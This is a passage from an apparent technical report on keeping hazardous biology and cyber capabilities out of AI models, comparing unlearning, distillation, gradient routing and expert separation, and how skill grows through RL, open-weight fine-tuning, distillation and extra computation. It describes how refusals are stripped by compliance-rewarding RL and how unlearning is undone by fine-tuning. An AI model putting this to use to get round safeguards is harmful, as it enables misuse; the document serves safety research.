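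People can get past refusals with a well-chosen prompt or remove them with further training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, found that attackers with ten tries could still get past the safeguards of major models about half the time. They also describe many open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to carry out harmful tasks or disable safeguards.

### Erasing knowledge by unlearning

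Unlearning trains a model on hazardous text to make it worse at the subject. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, so each update makes the hazardous text harder for the model to predict. This easily damages other abilities too. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to the open-weight model Qwen3.5. Its score on WMDP-Bio, the biology proxy test used in *Deep Ignorance*, fell from 83.2 per cent to 25, the score expected from guessing. But its MMLU score also fell from 82.4 to 28.1, and its school mathematics score fell from 85.8 to zero.

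Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is more selective. It works on the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model reads a token. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

L = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over general tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the hidden state at one chosen layer, and h₀ is its value before unlearning. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push h in that direction, and α sets the weight on general text.

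One part of the formula pulls the hidden states of hazardous tokens towards the same meaningless point, and another keeps the hidden states of general tokens where they were. When the model processes text about the hazardous subject, its later layers therefore receive meaningless input and its answers fail. Jin and colleagues changed only three of Qwen3.5's 40 layers this way. The model's WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2 to 44.1 per cent, while its MMLU score stayed at 82.4 per cent.

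### Why the knowledge comes back

RMU can't have erased much of the knowledge, since ordinary training brings it back. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed. The model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the 84.0 per cent that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

Across three models, the fine-tuning restored 64 to 97 per cent of what RMU had removed in biology, and 37 to 67 per cent on WMDP-Cyber, a similar set of questions about cyber offence. Training on the hazardous subject itself can restore an ability much faster. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

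The fine-tuning in this experiment was the kind developers routinely do after pretraining, not an attack, so a developer that applies RMU before the later stages may undo it by accident. It makes more sense to unlearn at the end and then test the finished model.

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the quick recovery. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Its weights evidently still held something useful about Korean that no longer affected its predictions.

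This is a problem for testing as well as for unlearning. To find out whether a model is as hard to retrain as one that never saw the hazardous subject, a developer has to try retraining both, even if the two behave exactly alike.

### Distilling the model after unlearning

In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a third model from random weights to copy the oracle. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. This suggested that distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one could make unlearning last. The fresh model learns the behaviour that the unlearned model still shows, but it never had the hidden knowledge.

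Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. One task was to remove Korean, and another was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The distilled models relearned the missing ability more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

The student's performance depends on how well the unlearning worked. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems right. With another method, which makes the model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject, the figures were 80 and 1.3 per cent. Distillation helped RMU less than it helped the other method.

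Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They set the student's starting weights to

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

where α (unrelated to the α in RMU) sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. They then distilled the undamaged teacher into this student until it recovered at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the abilities they wanted to keep, or had gone through the pretraining data once. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair longer.

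At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues say this took 60 to 80 per cent of the compute needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The method would suit a developer that discovers a hazard late and has no labels for its corpus.

The saving in compute may be smaller than the saving in training steps, which is what Lee and colleagues measured, because each distillation step also requires running the teacher. By the standard estimate of operations per token, running the teacher adds about a third to the compute for each step. That would bring the total to between 80 and 107 per cent of the compute needed for retraining.

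Results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic open-weight model from Google. The method slowed relearning of the WMDP subjects but lowered MMLU scores by about 5 per cent, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

Their experiments also don't show whether a fresh student would keep the skills a teacher had learned in RL, which are much of the product for a model like Beam. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so unlearning beforehand would add little cost for them. But distillation gives this protection only if the student starts with fresh or badly damaged weights, because a student that starts from the original pretrained checkpoint already has the knowledge.

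### Confining knowledge to removable parts

When a model trains on a piece of text, the training process computes a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight so that the model predicts that text better. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that hazardous text updates only a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve some of the network's weights for the hazardous subject from the start of pretraining. When a classifier labels text hazardous, the model uses all its weights to predict it, but only the reserved weights change. When the classifier labels text safe, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, so the model learns to predict such text without them. Training proceeds normally on text the classifier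 is unsure about.

Confining a subject to reserved weights handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have learned a subject from labelled examples, similar unlabelled examples tend to update those weights too. With filtering, any hazardous document the filter misses trains the whole model.

Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, compared with 13 million after RMU. The attacker also needed 92 million tokens after strict filtering, so deleting the reserved weights was about as durable as never teaching the subject. The masking slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by 6 per cent.

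In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a separate removable module for each of several subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They could then switch modules on for particular users, and one training run produced five versions of the model that would otherwise have taken five runs. The method closely matched data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

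In another test, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data. With the relevant modules removed, their model predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as the ordinary model after 85 per cent. But their test of tamper resistance was mild, because it allowed an attacker only about half a million tokens.

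They also tried adding the hazardous knowledge late. They trained a base model on filtered data, froze it, and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each restricted subject. The adapters matched the modules when the labels were complete, which supports the core of Rathi and Radford's plan for vetted users, but did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. Performance also usually fell when several adapters were active at once. The method requires a filtered model, so it can't help a developer whose model already has the knowledge.

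### Separating knowledge after pretraining

Jin and colleagues tried to separate knowledge that a model had already learned. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. Beam is also a mixture-of-experts model, so a developer could in principle apply REX to it.

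REX finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses more than general text does. It copies them as new experts and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text cannot use them, and the router learns to route the two kinds of text separately. For biology, this took about 210 to 270 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a normal mid-training stage.

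The developer then deletes the new experts and applies RMU to the remaining ones, because they still hold some of the knowledge. The developer can reattach the new experts for its own fine-tuning and for vetted users, and delete them again before public release. In Qwen3.5, reattaching them raised the WMDP-Bio score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent, so they held most of the knowledge that the public version lacked.

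Fine-tuning had very different effects depending on whether the new experts were attached. The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, then fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
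| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where fine-tuning brought back less of the knowledge because much of it went into new experts that they later deleted. This result is useful for a developer doing its own fine-tuning. But someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the row above is a better guide to what they could recover.

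For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, those scores are almost the same as after deletion without RMU. Fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU and left only the effect of the deletion, about 20 points. This is still better than using RMU alone, since fine-tuning then restored nearly everything in those two models. But the fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, and an attacker who used text on the hazardous subject might recover more.

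REX also made the models lose some useful knowledge. After deletion and RMU, MMLU scores were 4 to 6 points lower than those of the original models. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the loss, so a medical researcher would notice it much more than a programmer would.

### Could separation begin in mid-training or RL?

REX is the best evidence that separation can begin after pretraining, since its short extra run on selected text resembles mid-training. In an ablation on Intern-S2, the WMDP-Bio score after deletion was 68.4 per cent with gradient masking but without REX's other training rules, and 64.3 per cent with the full method. Masking controls where new knowledge goes but has little effect on knowledge already spread through the network. The stronger results from Shilov and colleagues and from Roland and colleagues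 come from models trained with masking throughout pretraining.

None of the three studies introduced masking during RL. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation, and Jin and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning.

In RL, a developer knows which environment each attempt came from, so it could send all updates from attack tasks to a removable module without needing a classifier. But ordinary coding tasks would still update the rest of the model. If attack skills develop from general coding ability, as Anthropic says they did in Mythos Preview, those skills would remain after the module was deleted. The public version would then be much like a model trained with task exclusion.

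### Comparing the options

| Method | What it changes | Tamper resistance | Cost to useful skill | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suppression:** refusal training, safe completions | Willingness to help | Low | Refusal of some harmless requests | After RL |
| **Removal:** RMU | Hidden states for the subject | Low, even against ordinary fine-tuning | Small on most general tests | After RL |
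| **Removal:** unlearning, then distillation | Most or all of the weights | Near that of filtering in small models | About 5 per cent on MMLU in one short test | After pretraining; untested after RL |
| **Separation:** masking throughout pretraining | Where the model stores the subject | Near that of filtering in small models | 6 per cent slower training in one test | Start of pretraining |
| **Separation:** REX | Moves part of the knowledge to removable experts | Partial | 4 to 6 points on MMLU, mostly in biology and health | After pretraining; untested in RL |

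Suppression is more reliable for a closed model than for an open-weight one, because outsiders can reach a closed model only through the developer's service. They can search for prompts that get past its refusals, but they can't retrain the weights unless the developer offers fine-tuning. The developer can also watch for successful attacks and train the model to resist them.

One person can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and share the result with everyone else, so any ability the developer wants to keep from the public must be absent from the weights before release. A closed model would need the same protection if someone stole its weights, so its developer can rely on suppression only to the extent that it can keep the weights secure.

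## How capability can grow after the planned training

A developer tests and safeguards one version of a model, but the model's abilities can keep growing without a new pretraining run. The developer can run more RL, and anyone who has the weights can train them further. A rival can train its own model on the first model's answers. Even if the weights stay the same, a user can supply documents, tools and more computation. These routes weaken different safeguards, and the evidence is much better for some routes than for others.

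### More RL on one base model

A developer keeps its checkpoints and RL environments after finishing a model, so it can add harder tasks and continue training. This mostly adds skill, because the model learned most of what it knows in pretraining. Filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data should therefore keep much of its effect. But earlier test results go out of date, and excluding hazardous tasks has a lasting effect only if the developer does it in every new round of training.

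The best evidence would be a family of models with a documented common base, each given the same hazard tests. The closest example is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra training raised scores on some exploit tests but not on others.

Claude Mythos Preview shows a clearer gain. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into one index and used it to compare an early checkpoint of the model with the version Anthropic gave to partners in April 2026. The early checkpoint scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which was roughly 3 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while the April version was roughly 7 months ahead. The later training therefore added about as much cyber skill as four months of ordinary industry progress. That figure is rough, because Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals run from 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5 and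 from 3 to 13 months for the April version.

Epoch AI doesn't say what training separated the two versions, so RL may not explain the whole gain. The gain also came before release. Still, the example shows that testing an earlier checkpoint can mislead. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. Epoch AI points out that this was nearly true of the early checkpoint, which was the version tested in some of the benchmark results.

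OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that capture-the-flag scores nearly tripled in the three months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If SemiAnalysis is right that the whole GPT-5 series shares one base model, that gain required no new pretraining.

A more recent pair is GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI announced less than three months apart. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of both models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

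GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while Sol never succeeded. By success rate, the two Astra models look identical. But the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 to $168, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A test that only records success or failure would have missed this improvement. (A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the results say little about breaking in from outside.)

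The two Astra models may share a base, but this is only a guess based on their version numbers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as calling the GPT-6.2 models its most capable releases for cyber tasks. In biology, he writes, scores fell slightly on the tests for OpenAI's "High" threshold and rose slightly on those for "Critical". The biology results would fit a shared base. They are roughly what one would expect if the extra training added skill but little knowledge, though one pair of models can't establish that.

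AISI's broader measurements also show cyber skill growing faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. These figures cover models from several companies, some presumably built on new base models, so they don't isolate the effect of RL.

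### What outsiders can add to open weights

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber offence. The researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

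The refusals were easy to remove. A further round of RL that rewarded compliance reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

For biology, the researchers ran RL with a web browser and specialist questions, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cyber offence, they used 264 school-level, university-level and ungraded capture-the-flag challenges, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. In biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

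| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better, even before fine-tuning |
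| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not tested |
| Simulated network attacks | Both scored zero without hints | Not tested |

Biology scores rose substantially during the training. The released model refused to answer the questions about creating biological threats, so it scored zero. The fine-tuned version beat the researchers' estimate of 20 per cent for human experts on those questions, but it remained below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after the targeted practice.

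The cyber training achieved much less, raising the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. The researchers also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and various ways of choosing the best of several attempts, but none of these added more than four percentage points. The model's failures usually came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools or giving up on a promising approach, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

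OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. But it used its best RL methods, which few attackers could match, and an outside organisation, SecureBio, helped run some of the biology tests.

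The study gives stronger evidence about refusals than about the highest capability an attacker could reach. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding the browser, neither of which requires teaching the model much biology. In cyber offence, gpt-oss never refused the test tasks and had already gone through extensive RL for general agentic work, so training on 264 more challenges could add little.

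A stronger starting model might benefit more from the same training. The mistakes that limited gpt-oss were failures of general competence, and newer models make fewer of them. GPT-5.5 did improve with OpenAI's later cyber training, although some of that improvement may come from fewer refusals. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

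Their comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness. They didn't fine-tune those models or give them the same browsing tools. The study therefore underestimates what an attacker could already do with those models, and probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

OpenAI had roughly halved the biology text in gpt-oss's pretraining data, in addition to removing some hazardous material. The study found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Halving the text on a subject seems to achieve little, which is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter tried to remove nearly all of it. Wallace and colleagues think an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on the missing text, but they didn't test this.

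### Copying skill from a stronger model

Distillation also lets outsiders copy a model's abilities without its developer's permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, describes distillation as a cost-effective way to transfer skills between models.

Someone sends many tasks to the teacher, saves its responses, discards those that a program can identify as wrong, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The responses may include the teacher's reasoning, so the student can learn how the teacher breaks up problems, notices mistakes and changes course. The teacher can also judge which of two answers is better, and those judgements can guide the student's training.

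Yue et al. and Cai et al. showed that a teacher's solutions can extend a student's abilities where RL alone does not, though neither group used hazardous tasks.

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI studied how cyber skill transfers from a teacher model to a student model. It trained two copies of the same student on the teacher's work in programming and defensive security. The training data for one copy included the teacher's exact reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides, while the data for the other included only what an ordinary user sees, such as summaries of the reasoning.

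OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as RL, that copy was ahead only with the largest amount of computation OpenAI tested, and the other copy did better with less computation.

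OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of attack skills. The results support this only weakly, since RL removed the advantage of exact reasoning at every level of computation except the highest. OpenAI also compared two kinds of teacher data with each other, which doesn't show how much either student learned from the teacher. Measuring that would require a third copy with the same amount of training and no teacher. In independent work, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) similarly found that some defences that seem effective straight after distillation fail once the student goes through RL.

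Copying also doesn't always work. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on an early o3 version's successful solutions to security challenges, but gpt-oss's scores didn't improve. They used at most a few hundred challenges, and o3 may not have been far enough ahead of gpt-oss for its solutions to add much.

When distillation works, it weakens refusals, because a student can learn a teacher's skills without learning when the teacher would refuse. A teacher that refuses to write exploits may still teach debugging and persistence, which seem to carry over to attacks. Distillation could also accidentally undo task exclusion. If a developer left attack tasks out of its own RL but trained on the outputs of another model whose RL included them, its model might still gain some of the skill.

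OpenAI has a commercial reason to call distillation a safety problem, because a competitor that copies its models can sell something similar without paying for the original research. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed the US government to act against distillation by Chinese companies, and that Trump administration officials have threatened sanctions. In the November post, OpenAI attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi.

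OpenAI also says that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. If that's accurate, many people are trying to copy its models, but the count doesn't show whether any of them has obtained a dangerous skill. The company's tests of its defences are more informative. Automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, these defences help only to the extent that a student needs the hidden reasoning, and in OpenAI's own study the student with summaries sometimes did better.

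Good independent evidence therefore supports the general claim that a teacher model can extend a student's abilities. The public evidence for the claim that distillation is already spreading attack skills comes mostly from a company that would benefit from restrictions on distillation.

### Documents supplied by the user

A user can also give a model information that it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the *Deep Ignorance* models with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each drawn from the abstract of a biology paper. They had a language model write the questions so that a non-expert would find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well.

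Circuit breaking, the late safeguard that further training easily undoes, worked better than filtering on this test. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to give the right answer even when it was in the prompt. This is presumably because the safeguard disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Each method therefore makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, but no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

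This test shows that a model trained on filtered data can still read an answer in a short abstract, but most of what a weapons project would require is much harder. The user would first have to find the right papers, and the model would have to judge which were reliable and apply them to an experiment that had gone wrong. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can search for a document could read it without the model. That may be true for an expert, but a novice might need the model to explain it.

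The gpt-oss study suggests that retrieval matters more in biology than in cyber offence. Browsing was one of the two main sources of the gain in biology. On the security challenges, the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing found something useful only 4 per cent of the time. This fits the earlier distinction between knowledge and skill, since a document can supply a missing fact more easily than it can make a model reliable over a long task.

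### More computation at the time of use

The simplest way to use more computation is to repeat the attempt. Wallace and colleagues extended a curve fitted to their results and estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional security challenge to solve 75 per cent of them at least once. They think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but probably not on a live system.

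On the biology questions, the researchers had several copies of the model answer independently and took the most common answer. Adding more copies didn't improve the scores. Voting can correct occasional errors, but it can't supply a fact that most of the copies lack.

How much a larger token budget helps also depends on the model. In its notes on AISI's simulated networks, Epoch AI writes that GPT-4o stopped improving well before its limit of 10 million tokens. For the newer models, Epoch AI used runs with 100 million tokens. A model can use a budget that large only if it keeps track of its work and recovers from mistakes, and RL trains both abilities. Further RL and extra computation can therefore reinforce each other.

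A test with a small budget may give the wrong impression of a model's capability. In OpenAI's distillation study, the student with exact reasoning looked worse after RL except at the largest budget. GPT-5.6-Cyber also trailed Sol by less on ExploitBench when OpenAI doubled the number of turns. Testers who want to know what a determined attacker could do should measure performance at several budgets and check whether it is still rising at the largest one.

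The computation can be cheap. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These runs used a version of the model without cyber safeguards that ordinary customers can't access. A real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid detection by anyone monitoring it.

### Which routes are new, and what they cost

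Before RL became a large part of training, people were already fine-tuning open models, copying the outputs of closed ones and giving models documents. Later-stage training has changed what they can gain from these methods.

| Route | What later-stage training changed | What an attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| More RL by the developer | Skill at long tasks can rise between versions with no new base | Access to the new version and a way past its safeguards |
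| Training on open weights | Attackers can use tasks with automatic scoring as well as text | Suitable tasks or text, expertise and computing power |
| Distillation | Teachers produce long reasoning to copy, and RL can follow | A large set of outputs and a capable student |
| Supplied documents | Models can search and read over many steps | The right documents and the ability to use the advice |
| More computation | Models can make progress over much longer runs | Money, time and a way to check the results |

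Repeated RL by the developer is the most clearly new route, because it can quickly change a model's hazardous skills without changing the base model. It also leaves less warning before a model crosses a threshold. Removing refusals and supplying documents are the oldest routes, and they would still exist if developers stopped using RL.

Developers can fairly reply that every route still requires knowledge or resources that some attackers lack. A person without scientific training may not know which papers to give a filtered model, and a small criminal group is unlikely to assemble the staff, data and computing power that Wallace and colleagues assumed. A government could assemble them, but it may already employ specialists with more expertise than the model can provide.

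The resources used in these attacks vary enormously, however. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 34 GPU-hours, while the attacker in the gpt-oss study had a budget of at least a million dollars. The smaller attack only partly restored the missing knowledge, and gpt-oss still scored below o3 on most tests after the larger one, so neither figure shows what it would take to produce a dangerous model. A claim of tamper resistance means little unless it specifies how much training and data were used to test it.

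One person can pay to fine-tune or distil a model and then publish the weights for everyone to use. Someone who runs 367 attempts against one target, however, has to pay again for the next target.

Better starting models lower the cost further because they leave the attacker less to do. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by how much capability it added beyond existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each pass that kind of comparison and still together take open-weight models to the "High" threshold or beyond.

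## How much lead time the later safeguards need

Each safeguard has to be ready by a particular point in a model's development. A data filter must be working before the model trains on the data, whereas a classifier that blocks dangerous requests isn't needed until customers get access. Build times also differ, so a developer may have to start work on a safeguard based on a forecast, long before any test can show that the model is dangerous. Intervening later in training reduces how far ahead the developer must forecast for some safeguards but not for others.

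### Calculating the lead time

Let M be the month in which a test can first show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Let R be the month in which a safeguard must be ready, and B the number of months it takes to build. The developer has to start by month R − B, so the lead time is

L = M − (R − B)

If L is positive, the developer must start building L months before it has a measurement. If L is zero or negative, the build time fits between the measurement and the deadline, so the developer can wait for the measurement before starting.

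A developer that waits until month M to start will finish in month M + B, which is L months after the deadline. It then has to hold the model back for L months or go ahead without the safeguard.

### A hypothetical new model

In this example, the schedule and the build times in the table are invented. A developer starts pretraining in month 0, mid-training in month 4 and RL in month 5. It first measures a threshold crossing in month 6 and plans to release the model in month 8.

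| Safeguard | Deadline (R) | Build time (B) | Latest start (R − B) | Lead time (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filter | Month 0 | 3 months | Month −3 | 9 months |
| Mid-training filter | Month 4 | 3 months | Month 1 | 5 months |
| Task exclusion | Month 5 | 1 month | Month 4 | 2 months |
| Release classifier | Month 8 | 6 months | Month 2 | 4 months |

Task exclusion takes a month because the developer only has to decide which RL tasks are hazardous and remove them. The release classifier takes six months because the developer has to collect examples, train the classifier, attack it and fix the weaknesses. The classifier is due three months after task exclusion, but the developer has to start on it two months earlier.

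The delay from waiting for the measurement also depends on how much training the developer would have to repeat. If it started on the classifier in month 6, it would release the model in month 12 instead of month 8, without retraining. If it started on task exclusion instead, it could begin a new RL run from the mid-training checkpoint in month 7 and release the model in month 10. A pretraining filter would be ready in month 9, but the developer would then have to retrain the whole model, which would delay release until month 17.

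### A hypothetical update with more RL

Suppose the developer only runs more RL on a finished model. Training starts in month 0, the developer measures a crossing at month 1.5, and it plans to release the update in month 3. The same six-month classifier needs a lead time of 1.5 − (3 − 6) = 4.5 months.

That is only half a month more than for the new model, but the developer has to start on the classifier three months before the update's training begins, whereas for the new model it could start two months into pretraining. If it releases updates like this back to back, the previous update is only starting RL at that point, so the developer would have to decide whether the next update needs the classifier before it had tested the previous one.

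Reusing a base model also lengthens the lead time for pretraining filters. If pretraining began a year before the update, the filter had to be ready 13.5 months before the measurement. It takes three months to build, so the lead time is 16.5 months. Once the developer is planning the update, it can add such a filter only by replacing the base model.

### How much growth each forecast must cover

Suppose the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, a little faster than AISI's February 2026 estimate for cyber tasks. Capability measured this way then grows by a factor of 2^(L/4) over a lead time of L months.

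The table compares this with AISI's earlier and slower estimate of eight months per doubling. The last column assumes that the threshold lies at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and gives the length of task that models on the four-month trend could complete when work on the safeguard had to begin. (This is only an illustration. The thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI use describe kinds of harm and don't set a task length.)

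| Safeguard | Lead time | Growth, doubling in 4 months | Growth, doubling in 8 months | Task length when work begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filter, update on a year-old base | 16.5 months | 17.4 times | 4.2 times | 55 minutes |
| Pretraining filter, new model | 9 months | 4.8 times | 2.2 times | 3.4 hours |
| Mid-training filter, new model | 5 months | 2.4 times | 1.5 times | 6.7 hours |
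| Release classifier, update | 4.5 months | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 7.3 hours |
| Release classifier, new model | 4 months | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 8 hours |
| Task exclusion, new model | 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 11.3 hours |

A developer deciding on a pretraining filter would therefore have to take a 16-hour threshold seriously when the best models could handle tasks of only about three and a half hours. If it wrongly assumed the eight-month rate, it would underestimate the finished model's capability by more than half. For task exclusion, the same mistake would produce an underestimate of only about 16 per cent.

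Steady doubling is also a generous assumption, because capability can jump between one model and the next. Outsiders could judge these forecasts more easily if developers published them. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that before a training run, companies could declare, publicly or only to trusted partners, how capable they expect the model to be and whether it will approach a risk threshold.

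### Testing checkpoints during RL

A developer can make M earlier by testing checkpoints while RL is still running. This idea predates the recent growth of RL. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* argues for evaluating models during development because new capabilities can appear then. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that companies' policies typically call for tests during training and both before and after deployment.

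OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective compute" doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute usually means computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

This kind of rule suits pretraining better than RL. If RL uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, it raises the total by only 10 per cent, which never triggers a test. Even Beam's unusually large RL run would have triggered at most one test. The adjustment for better methods should in principle solve this, since a very productive RL run would count for more than its raw compute. But the developer would have to estimate the adjustment from the model's performance, which means testing the model before knowing whether a test is due.

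Testing at fixed intervals avoids this problem. If a model crosses a threshold just after one test, the developer won't find out until it has analysed the results of the next one. With weekly tests that take five days, the longest delay is 12 days. With monthly tests it is about 35 days, which would use up most of the month and a half between measurement and release in the hypothetical update.

Developers may also need to test more often during RL than the industry trend suggests. Epoch AI's comparison of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview implies that the later training added about four months' worth of ordinary progress in cyber skill. If a developer achieved that in a four-week run, capability would double in four weeks instead of the usual four months, rising about 19 per cent between weekly tests. A developer that set an alarm at half the threshold, expecting four months' warning,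 would get only four weeks in such a run.

OpenAI's first framework called for fine-tuning the model for dangerous capabilities and then testing it both with and without safeguards. This kind of elicitation uses a version that doesn't refuse requests and the tools and computing time a determined attacker would have. It takes skilled people and further training of the model, so few developers could repeat it every week. Developers could instead run automatic tests weekly and the full tests at a few points, or whenever the automatic scores jump.

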